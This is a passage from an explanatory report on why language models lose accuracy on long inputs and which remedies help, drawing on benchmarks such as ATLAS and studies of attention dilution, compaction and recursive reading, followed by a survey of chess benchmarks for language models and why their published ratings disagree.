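LEAPS leaves out ordinary work such as answering questions from documents. Huang and colleagues' ATLAS benchmark (May 2026) tested 26 models on a wider range of tasks, most of them at eight lengths from 8K to one million tokens.

ATLAS sorts its tasks into three categories. The foundational category contains MRCR with eight needles, GraphWalks, and a test of combining scattered facts. The application category covers document questions, learning from labeled examples, understanding code, and remembering long conversations. The holistic assessment category consists of two existing sets of difficult questions, kept at their original lengths.

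For each task in the first two categories, the researchers plot the score against length and take the average height of the line. Each length is double the one before, so the stretch from 512K to one million tokens makes up half of the axis. The results at 512K and one million together make up 63% of the full-range score's weight, and the result at 8K makes up less than half a percent. The researchers also calculate a score for lengths up to 128K.

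The ATLAS score is the harmonic mean of the three category scores, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This pulls the total toward the weakest category. Kimi-Linear, for example, scored 63.5, 47.8 and 29.4 up to 128K. An ordinary average would be 46.9, but its ATLAS score is 42.4. Because the third category has the same value in both versions of the score, the total understates how much a model loses on longer inputs.

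On inputs of up to 128K tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 77.8, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.1 and GPT-5.5 at 74.6. Over the full range of lengths, Opus 4.6 scored highest at 70.5, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5 and GPT-5.5 at 67.8. Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% of its score from the shorter version to the full one, the smallest loss of any model. The average loss was 24.3%. When the researchers scored each length separately, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash declined gradually, losing 5 to 15 points between 128K and one million tokens.

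Other models' scores fell sharply between 128K and 256K. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7, an open-weight model run without reasoning, fell from 30.1 to 7.0.

Some of these sharp drops may not reflect a loss of ability. When an input was longer than a model's context window, the researchers cut out its middle, so the model may never have seen the passage it needed. GPT-5.2, whose window was too short for inputs of 512K tokens or more, fell from fourth place to eighth when the score was extended to the full range. Its score for document questions fell from 74.9 to 30.5, but it still scored 98.0 on learning from labeled examples. Cutting out the middle would produce this pattern, since it can remove the one passage that answers a question but leaves plenty of examples. The result is just as bad for a user with a million-token file, but fixing it would require a longer window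 rather than better reading.

Truncation can't explain every drop in score on long inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, yet its MRCR score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the longer inputs were included, while it still scored 98.3 on learning from examples. Redundancy probably explains the difference between the two tasks. A model that misses a tenth of the examples can still learn the rule from the others, but it can't recover a missed passage from the rest of the input.

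### Questions about a collection of documents

Companies often use language models to answer questions about their own documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (March 2026) used 172 billion tokens to measure how well 35 models do this. All the models were open-weight, so the results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Roig filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to turn them into documents, so the correct answers were known in advance and could not have appeared in any model's training text. Some questions were about a fact in a single document. Others required counts, sums or comparisons across many documents. A third group was about people or things that did not exist, and the correct reply was that the documents contained no such information.

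Of the 35 models, 26 could take inputs of both 32K and 128K tokens. Their overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points from the shorter length to the longer. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only one model improved, a very small one that was wrong most of the time at both lengths.

A model that scores well at 128K tokens may fail on somewhat longer inputs. GLM 4.6 scored 93.3% at 32K and 85.8% at 128K, but 37.7% at 200K, a length it officially supports. GLM 4.7, whose score had dropped the least up to 128K, fell to 57.1% at 200K. Qwen3 Next 80B declined steadily, from 93.9% at 32K to 87.9% at 128K and 82.7% at 200K.

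Invented answers also became more common as inputs grew longer. On questions about things that did not exist, the lowest rate for any model was 1.2% at 32K, 3.2% at 128K and 10.3% at 200K. The rise from 128K to 200K exaggerates the trend, because only 11 models took the 200K test and GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rates at the two shorter lengths, was not among them. It is fairer to compare each model with itself. With every model at its best setting, the rate rose between 32K and 128K for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. GLM 4.6 was the extreme case, inventing answers to 7% of these questions at 32K and about 70% at 200K.

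Questions about things missing from the input depend on all of it, because no passage states that something is absent. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32K, but invented an answer to 53% of the questions about things that did not exist.

In the study, the same model also answers both kinds of question about the same documents, so retrieving information can be compared directly with using it. Qwen3 Coder 480B was tested on questions about one document and questions across many, and at 32K it scored 93% on both kinds. At 200K, it scored 82% on single-document questions and 61% on multi-document questions.

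### Small differences in recall or a separate ability?

Models with similar recall scores clearly differ on these tests. It is less clear that the tests measure a different ability, because small errors compound. Two models less than a point apart on single facts can be far apart when an answer depends on 50 lines of the input. The cup game, GraphWalks and Qwen3 Coder's sums across documents could all be magnifying small differences in recall, especially since a longer collection has more documents to add up.

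Some correlations in ATLAS support this explanation. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between MRCR and GraphWalks at 128K was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. A demanding recall test therefore predicts quite well which models can follow links, although the easier tests used by Yen and colleagues do not. In their results, most of the state-tracking datasets also correlate strongly with those for pattern learning, which makes it harder to separate the two abilities as LEAPS is meant to do.

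Compounding errors cannot easily explain why one model beats another on one kind of task but loses to it on another. Over the full range of lengths, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 12 points on ATLAS's foundational tasks and lost to it by 10 points on the applications. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07) between MRCR and understanding code. But the application tasks also require knowledge and programming skill, which a model may be weak at even with short inputs. These results are good evidence against choosing a model by its recall score, but weaker evidence that using a long input is a separate ability.

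A better experiment would give each model the same problem twice, once in full and once with only the relevant lines. A model that solves only the short version has trouble finding those lines or keeping them apart from the rest. If it fails both, it has trouble with the operation itself. Another check would be to test newer models. LEAPS included GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which did much better on MRCR near a million tokens. If compounding errors are the main cause, Astra should be far better than Sol at following the cups. If Astra is no better, Sol's failures were not due to poor recall.

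## Why accuracy falls as inputs grow, and what reduces the fall

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to pass information from one part of a text to another. Attention becomes harder to focus as the text gets longer, which is a common explanation for the failures on long inputs. It isn't the only explanation, because in some experiments accuracy fell even though the model could not attend to the extra text.

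### Attention and dilution

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. To score an earlier token, a head takes a list of numbers from that token and another from the token being revised, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. In "The vase fell because the cat pushed it", a head might give "vase" a high score when the model processes "it".

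The head then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, then

weight of token j = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then averages the information from the tokens using these weights. Since the weights sum to one, every extra token, even an irrelevant one, reduces the weights of the others.

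Suppose that a single head is looking for one target token among n others, which all have the same score, and that the target's score is higher by d. The target's weight is

e^d / (e^d + n)

If a target token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it about 22,000 times the weight of any one of them (e^10 ≈ 22,000). The target then gets 96% of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among 1,000,000. To keep 96% among a million, it would need a lead of 16.9. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, argues that this attention dilution makes models worse at prioritizing key information in long texts.

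A real model has many heads in many layers. Some heads may learn to give exact matches a much larger lead, and later layers can refine the results of earlier ones. Even a weight of 2% on the target may be enough, because if the other million tokens carry unrelated information, most of it cancels out in the average, leaving noise about a twentieth as large as the target's contribution. The cancellation fails when the other tokens resemble each other, as near-copies do. But some models came close to a perfect MRCR score at a million tokens in September 2026, so dilution doesn't make exact recall impossible at that length.

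### Distances that are rare in training

Attention scores would not depend on word order if nothing marked each token's position. Many models mark it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the two vectors used to compute each score by angles that grow with the tokens' positions. Position then affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A model has to learn from examples how to handle each distance, and training text contains few examples of long distances.

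*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how few pairs of tokens in training text are far apart. A full window of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbors but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. Many documents are also shorter than the window, so they contain no pairs at the longest distances. In SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of all pairs, although they are a quarter of the possible distances.

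The researchers then trained two small models from scratch, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. During training, they measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model with the longer window reached about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens of text, while the other needed about a trillion. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. How often a model was trained on a distance seems to have mattered more than the size of its window.

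An and colleagues also improved existing models without retraining them, by replacing rare long distances between tokens with shorter, familiar ones. With a shift of 40,000, for example, the model treats a token 100,000 places back as if it were about 60,000 places back. Seven open-weight models gained 18 points on average on the test with four needles. Since the models learned nothing new, they must already have been able to recognize the needles, and poorly learned distances had kept them from doing so. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers could not inspect the training data of most of them.

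Developers often extend a model's context window by stretching its position encoding to cover more tokens. LongChat-13B, a model from 2023, fitted the positions of a 16,384-token window into the range its base model had learned for 2,048 tokens. This made neighboring positions harder to tell apart, so the developers then trained the model further on long sequences.

### Lost in the middle, and context rot

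Researchers first noticed that accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 real Google queries, each accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and its position varied. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. Its accuracy could fall below 56.1% when the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30.

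Thirty passages of at most 100 tokens total only about 3,000 tokens, a tiny input by 2026 standards. The pattern has also changed since. *HELMET* (2024) reports that, in tests of up to 128K tokens, models generally favored the most recent text and often did better with a needle in the middle than at the start.

There are two accounts of why models do worse on information in the middle of an input. A later paper also called *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to training data, which rewards a model for recalling the start of a text and its most recent part. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the pattern from the structure of deep transformers, where it exists before any training. The second account leaves open whether special training could remove the weakness. There is some evidence that training helps. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), researchers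 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages placed throughout inputs of 4K to 32K tokens, and the weakness in the middle shrank considerably.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how input length affects accuracy in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma kept the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) the same and added irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle and the question were less similar in meaning. Chroma found no notable difference in accuracy across 11 needle positions.

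Chroma also added distractors, which are passages that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

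Dilution explains only part of this. In the single-head example, a distractor scoring just 1 below the target takes as much weight as 8,100 irrelevant tokens, which is why one similar passage can do so much harm. But adding other tokens doesn't change the ratio between the target's weight and the distractor's, so something else must make the two harder to tell apart in a long input. The cause could be poorly learned distances or errors that build up across layers.

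Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if people distrust long inputs, but others can check its results using the code it published. The bigger limitation is that its figures, from July 2025, come from older models. The best models of September 2026 are far better at telling near-copies apart, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them.

### When the model can find the evidence but still fails

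In all of these tests, a wrong answer may simply mean that the model didn't find the passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the information and the question. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 percentage points lower than on the short versions.

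The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the extra tokens so that they received no attention. Masking rules out dilution because softmax divides the weight among exactly the same tokens as in the short problem. Only the distance between the information and the question is greater. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points at 30,000 masked tokens, depending on the model and task, which supports An and colleagues' view that models handle long distances badly.

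In another version, the blank space came first and the information stood right before the question. The distance between them was as short as in the original problem, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B. Distance can't explain that loss, but dilution could, because the blank tokens were visible and took some of the attention weight. The two experiments suggest that the fall in accuracy has at least two causes.

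However, "perfect retrieval" is too strong a description. The recitation runs show that a model could copy the information when asked to, but they don't prove that it used all of it while solving the problem. The effect was much smaller in larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still got every sum right, and on grade-school math problems it lost 7 points while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Both models are old, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is in current ones.

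Models that reason at length may also lose accuracy because they reason less when the input is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares how much models write when solving the same problems with and without a long irrelevant text before them. With the extra text, Qwen3-32B wrote shorter chains of reasoning, even though it identified the text as irrelevant. Shorter reasoning will probably lead to more mistakes on hard problems, even if the model has interpreted the question correctly.

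Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model recites the relevant information, then solves the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose by 5.6 points with no essays, so not all of the improvement came from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points, on a test of questions about documents. Any relevant information the model leaves out of the recitation is unavailable when it solves the problem.

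### Training on longer texts

The most direct remedy is to train the model on more long inputs. This takes a lot of compute, because standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. An input of one million tokens is about 128 times as long as one of 8K, so it needs more than 16,000 times as many scores.

Longer training windows may also make a model worse at other things. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this in *Information Abundance Paradox*, also known as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They kept the amount of text the same and changed only the window. Every book had at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window always showed the model more of the same book.

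Scores on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192. Windows longer than these made results worse at all four sizes.

The researchers think a model stores less information in its parameters when that information is already in its input during training. If page 10 of a novel names the heroine's hometown and is still in the window when the name comes up again on page 300, the model can look it up instead of learning it. To separate this from the effect of length, they trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents were on the question's subject. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer, worse with no documents, and worse again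 when the documents supported a wrong answer.

The tests of the Gutenberg models were all short and included no supporting text, so the peak concerns what a model knows without help. It doesn't show that long training windows make a model worse at reading long inputs. The models were also tiny and trained on only 10 billion tokens, and the best window could be much longer for larger models trained on more text. Still, some released models show a similar pattern. The 128K version of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored below the 4K version on standard tests, even though it had been trained on more and longer text.

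A common compromise is to train mostly on short sequences and lengthen them near the end. MPT-30B, an open-weight model from 2023, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on 50 billion in sequences of 8,192.

### Changing how attention works

Another remedy is to make attention sharper as the input grows. Nakanishi's method multiplies every score by s × log n before the softmax, where n is the number of tokens and s is a constant. In the single-head example, a lead of d then gives the target a weight of

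n^(sd) / (n^(sd) + n)

If s × d is greater than 1, the weight rises with length. Models that Nakanishi trained with this change were significantly better at retrieving key information from long texts, and models that switched to it partway through training gained some of the benefit. How much sharpening a model needs depends on how the competing scores are spread. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a factor of about log n for one type of spread and about the square root of log n for another.

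Sparse attention goes further and excludes most tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them needn't change anything. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a version that first scores whole documents and keeps only a shortlist. If this cuts a million competing tokens to a thousand, the target in the single-head example is back at 96%. But the model can't use the right document if it doesn't make the shortlist, and a shortlist doesn't help with a question that depends on every document.

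A method that reduces the computation attention requires doesn't necessarily keep attention focused. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats the computation needed for long inputs and the dilution of attention as separate problems. Linear attention, for instance, reduces computation by not scoring every pair of tokens, but this doesn't automatically prevent dilution. A developer who advertises an efficient million-token window should therefore also publish the model's accuracy at that length.

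### Compaction and outside retrieval

Other remedies shorten the input instead of changing the model. One is compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a version in which the model also keeps an exact copy of the most recent steps. According to *Slipstream* (2026), software agents now routinely use compaction well before the context window is full, partly because long inputs make them less accurate.

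Compaction can lose important information because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. An agent repairing a program may drop a warning message that seems unimportant but later turns out to explain the fault. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work. It included only tasks that had been solved in all three trial runs before compaction. After compaction, the success rate was 56.7% on average and 68.5% for the best model.

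Some of these tasks would have failed on a fourth run anyway, because a task with only a 90% chance of success still passes three runs in a row 73% of the time. But such luck is unlikely to explain an average loss of 43 points.

With outside retrieval, a search program picks a few passages from a large collection and the model reads only those. This keeps the input short and works well when the answer is in one place. It fails if the search misses the relevant passage, and it works poorly for counts and other questions that depend on every document. Fetching more passages can help only slightly. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 20 to 50, accuracy improved by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude 1.3.

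### Reading an input piecemeal through code

A newer approach lets the model choose what to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model at first receives little more than the input's length and opening words, then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. To count complaints in 10,000 customer letters, it could write a loop that calls a language model on each letter and adds up the results, so no call has to process more than one letter.

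The researchers tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model answers questions whose evidence is spread over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, it must classify nearly every line of the input and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must compare nearly every pair of entries. The table shows scores in percent, with the average cost per task in brackets.

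| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M–11M tokens | OOLONG, 131K | OOLONG-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| With compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| With keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Code, no calls on pieces | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code with calls on pieces | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

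The gain on OOLONG is six more correct answers out of 50, which could be chance. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, write the summaries to save money.

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the benefit came from keeping the documents out of the model's window. Putting them in a file instead of the prompt raised the score of OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, from 0% to 94%. Calling the model on individual pieces of the input mattered more on OOLONG. Code alone did worse there than GPT-5 reading the whole input, because code can find a keyword in every line but can't judge what a line means.

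Piecemeal reading has drawbacks that don't show in the averages. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the average cost, because some runs continued for a long time without finding an answer. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that the method improved accuracy on complex tasks but reduced it on simple retrieval. Letting the called models make calls of their own also reduced accuracy, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. But GPT-5 improved from 58% to 76% on OOLONG-Pairs when Zhang and colleagues allowed three levels of calls. The difference may be due to how reliably each model writes code, since each level adds chances for a faulty program.

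Models can also learn to read this way. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MRCR problems with two needles and 64K tokens, and the skill carried over to problems with eight needles and a million tokens. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explores a likely reason, which is that each call reads only the short text for its own part of the problem. A longer input therefore requires more calls, but each call still resembles those in training.

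### Closing the gap or going round it

Someone with a question about a million-token file can reasonably say that such a harness closes the gap, because the answer is right more often and it makes no difference to them whether the model read the file in one pass or in a thousand pieces. People also use notes, indexes and search to work with documents they could never memorize. *Context Scaling* (2026) takes this view and treats the model and its infrastructure as one system to engineer and measure.

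But the harness doesn't improve the model's own ability to read long inputs. Without it, GPT-5 scored 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs at 32K tokens, about an eighth of its context window. The weakness returns whenever the harness is missing or the task is hard to divide. For example, if page 2 of a contract gives an ordinary word a special meaning, a model that reads only page 300 will misinterpret the word, because nothing on that page shows that it was defined earlier.

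It also matters whether the model or a person works out how to divide the task. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same harness on a test of long chains of reasoning. Its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The people who wrote the hints deserve part of the credit for that improvement. A general harness can fairly be counted as part of the system's ability if the model can use it on unfamiliar tasks without such help, but a harness that needs new instructions for each kind of task works around a limitation of the model.

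## Language models playing full games of chess

The record of a 40-move chess game takes up only a few hundred tokens, so a language model can easily find any part of it, but it has difficulty working out what the record implies. As in the game of balls under cups, each move changes the situation for the next one, and in chess an opponent is also trying to make the model's situation worse.

To play a full game, a model must track the position accurately over as many as 80 moves, 40 by each side. Most moves shift one piece, but a capture also removes one, and castling moves the king and a rook together. The positions of the pieces don't fully determine which moves are legal. For example, a player who has moved the king and then moved it back can no longer castle, even though the board looks the same.

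A model may know where every piece is and how it moves, yet still play an illegal move because it didn't check whether the move exposes its king. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a bishop on e2, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between the rook and the bishop are empty. The bishop moves diagonally, so any move would take it off the e-file and expose the king to the rook, which the rules forbid.

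The model must also plan against an opponent. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Karthik Tadepalli describes a game in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within the first six moves. When he asked the model about the losing move, he got a firm answer that it had no better one. In his experience, most games with language models go wrong later, after about 15 normal moves, when the model starts putting pieces on the wrong squares.

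Most published tests spare the model part of this work, by showing it the current board or a list of the legal moves.

### LLM CHESS and ChessArena, with models from 2025

In LLM CHESS, which Kolasani and colleagues published in December 2025, more than 50 models each played 30 games as Black against a player that picks its moves at random. A model loses if it fails three times to give a valid reply to one prompt, or if it uses ten rounds of conversation without making a move, for instance to ask for the board. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

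The table shows how the games ended, in percent.

| Model | Won by checkmate | Drew | Lost by breaking instructions | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, reasoning models | 45.4 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Average, other models | 0.7 | 24.6 | 71.9 | 2.8 |
| o3 (medium) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 (low) | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

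DeepSeek-R1 was never checkmated, but it lost 60% of its games by giving invalid replies. GPT-4o followed the instructions in every game but hardly ever beat an opponent that played without a plan. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, just short of the limit of 200.

The researchers also used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to judge individual moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort, so longer reasoning improved the quality of the moves as well as their form. Running several copies of o4-mini and having another copy combine their answers made little difference.

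The best models then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further level adds 125. Kolasani and colleagues tested o3 (low) against levels 1 to 5 and level 10, and calculated its rating as 758. They describe this as slightly above the average player on the site and far below a master.

The figure of 758 is probably too low an estimate of what the best models of 2025 could do. At medium effort, o3 won all 30 games against the random player, in about 20 moves each, but it did not play the Dragon engine. OpenAI's models also timed out more often at higher effort, and games against Dragon that ended in a timeout still counted.

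ChessArena, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, also tested models from 2025. Its 13 models played more than 800 games, mostly against one another, in four modes. In Bullet, the model must answer with only a move. Blitz allows some reasoning first, and Standard is for models trained to reason at length. In Blindfold, the model is given only the moves so far, as a conversation, and must work out the board position from them.

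Nearly all the models played badly in Bullet, and most did best in Blitz or Standard. Four of them, including o3 and GPT-4.1, still played competently in Blindfold, where they weren't shown a board. This is some of the best evidence that a few models could already keep track of a board in 2025.

No model beat Maia-1100, the engine that imitates human amateurs. A few did worse than a player choosing moves at random, mostly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move. Liu and colleagues gave most models a list of legal moves because the models couldn't play effectively without it. They also limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens per answer. A higher limit might have helped in difficult positions, so the results may understate how well these models can play.

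### Kaggle Game Arena and the models of 2026

Kaggle, which Google owns, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day knockout tournament between leading models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. A chess column in *The Spectator* called the quality of play woeful, though most games ended in checkmate instead of disqualification.

Six months later, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings on the chess leaderboard, a large improvement on the Gemini 2.5 generation, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the full results, from 40 games between each pair of models. Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash 1297, followed by o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had only 236, so its expected score against Gemini 3 Pro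 was about one point in 500 games.

The models played about equally well in the opening, and differences in strength appeared in the middlegame, possibly in part because opening moves are easy to memorize. When free to choose, all the models favored the Sicilian Defense, so the organizers ran a second competition in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed much the same.

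Google has an interest in a platform that ranks its models first, but an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts Gemini 3 Pro, o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same order. The models on this leaderboard play each other and several programs with known ratings on the chess site Lichess, and they aren't given a list of legal moves.

By November 2026, the leaderboard's top language model was Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 2243 at medium effort. That rating comes from only 13 games, and the leaderboard gives it a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2037 at medium effort and GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 at high effort, each from about 60 games. Those two ratings are too close to tell which model is stronger.

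ChessArena's finding about Maia-1100 is out of date. More than a dozen language models are rated above the engine's 1628 on this leaderboard, though some have played only a few games. On 5 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort beat the stronger Maia-1900 six times without attempting an illegal move.

### Why published ratings run from 758 to about 1,870 and beyond

Anyone who looks up how well language models play chess will find very different answers. The figure of 1,870 comes from the AI Chess Leaderboard, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1869 in April 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Another benchmark, ChessBench, is the work of the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. It gave the same model 1149, as reported in *ChessBench* (2026), a text about the benchmark that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July. (Brumfield's benchmark is not the dataset of ten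 million chess games that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) published under the same name.)

The table lists the highest rating each test gave a language model. A dash means the source gives no details.

| Test | Date | Top model | Rating | Basis of the scale | Legal moves listed? | When illegal moves lose the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS | December 2025 | o3 (low) | 758 | Dragon's chess.com ratings | On request | After three failed attempts |
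| Game Arena | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | Weakest model set to 0 | No | After four failed attempts |
| AI Chess Leaderboard | April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | – | – | – |
| ChessBench | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | – | – | – |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | Lichess ratings of Maia and other programs | No | At the second illegal move |

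Some of the spread is real progress. On the Lichess scale, o3 is rated 1334 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released ten months later, is rated 2178 at high effort. But progress can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro has three ratings more than 1,000 points apart. It also can't explain why o3 is rated 758, 1009 and 1334 on three different scales, although part of that difference may come from its effort setting.

Much of this comes from differences between the rating scales. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the ongoing public version of Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, warns against comparing chess.com ratings with those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Lichess ratings also differ from FIDE's. GPT-6 Astra's 1996 on Lichess corresponds to roughly 1763 with FIDE, according to a conversion based on a survey of players.

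The choice of opponents matters too, especially for weak models. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, the random player is rated 400 because that is the lowest possible Lichess rating, and nobody measured its strength against humans. Kolasani and colleagues instead calibrate the random player's rating through games against Dragon. The rating of a model that plays only slightly better than chance therefore depends heavily on how the random player is rated. The maintainer of the Lichess-scale leaderboard expects that strong models would do worse against people, who can find and exploit a model's recurring mistakes.

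The rule on illegal moves can matter even more. Suppose a model's first attempt at each move is legal 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Under FIDE's rules, where a second illegal move at any point loses the game, the model forfeits 60% of its 40-move games. If it loses only after four illegal attempts in a row, it forfeits about one game in 4,000. If 99.5% of its first attempts are legal, it forfeits fewer than 2% of games even under FIDE's rule.

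On the same day in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 won one game against the random player on the Lichess-scale leaderboard by checkmate in 19 moves and forfeited another after 16 moves for attempting two illegal moves. The forfeit gave the random player a full point.

The strict rule may also partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro's rating depends so much on reasoning effort. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, it is rated 1963 at high effort but 623 at medium effort. Its first attempts at a move are legal 99.7% of the time at high effort and 95.2% at medium. Part of the rating gap presumably also comes from the model choosing better moves when it reasons for longer.

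Giving a model a list of legal moves has varying effects, though it should raise the model's rating by preventing forfeits. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to request a list, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 61.7% to 36.7%. The score of o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, which could be chance in a test of 30 games. Liu and colleagues found that supplying a list can weaken play, perhaps because the model then picks a move from it without analyzing the position.

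The order of models can also depend on the test. GPT-5.5 comes second on ChessBench, 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, its rating at its highest effort setting is 501, which is more than 1,500 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and about the same as the random player's. Something about the leaderboard's set-up must suit GPT-5.5 badly. Either ranking alone would give the wrong idea of how well the model plays.

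### What an illegal move shows

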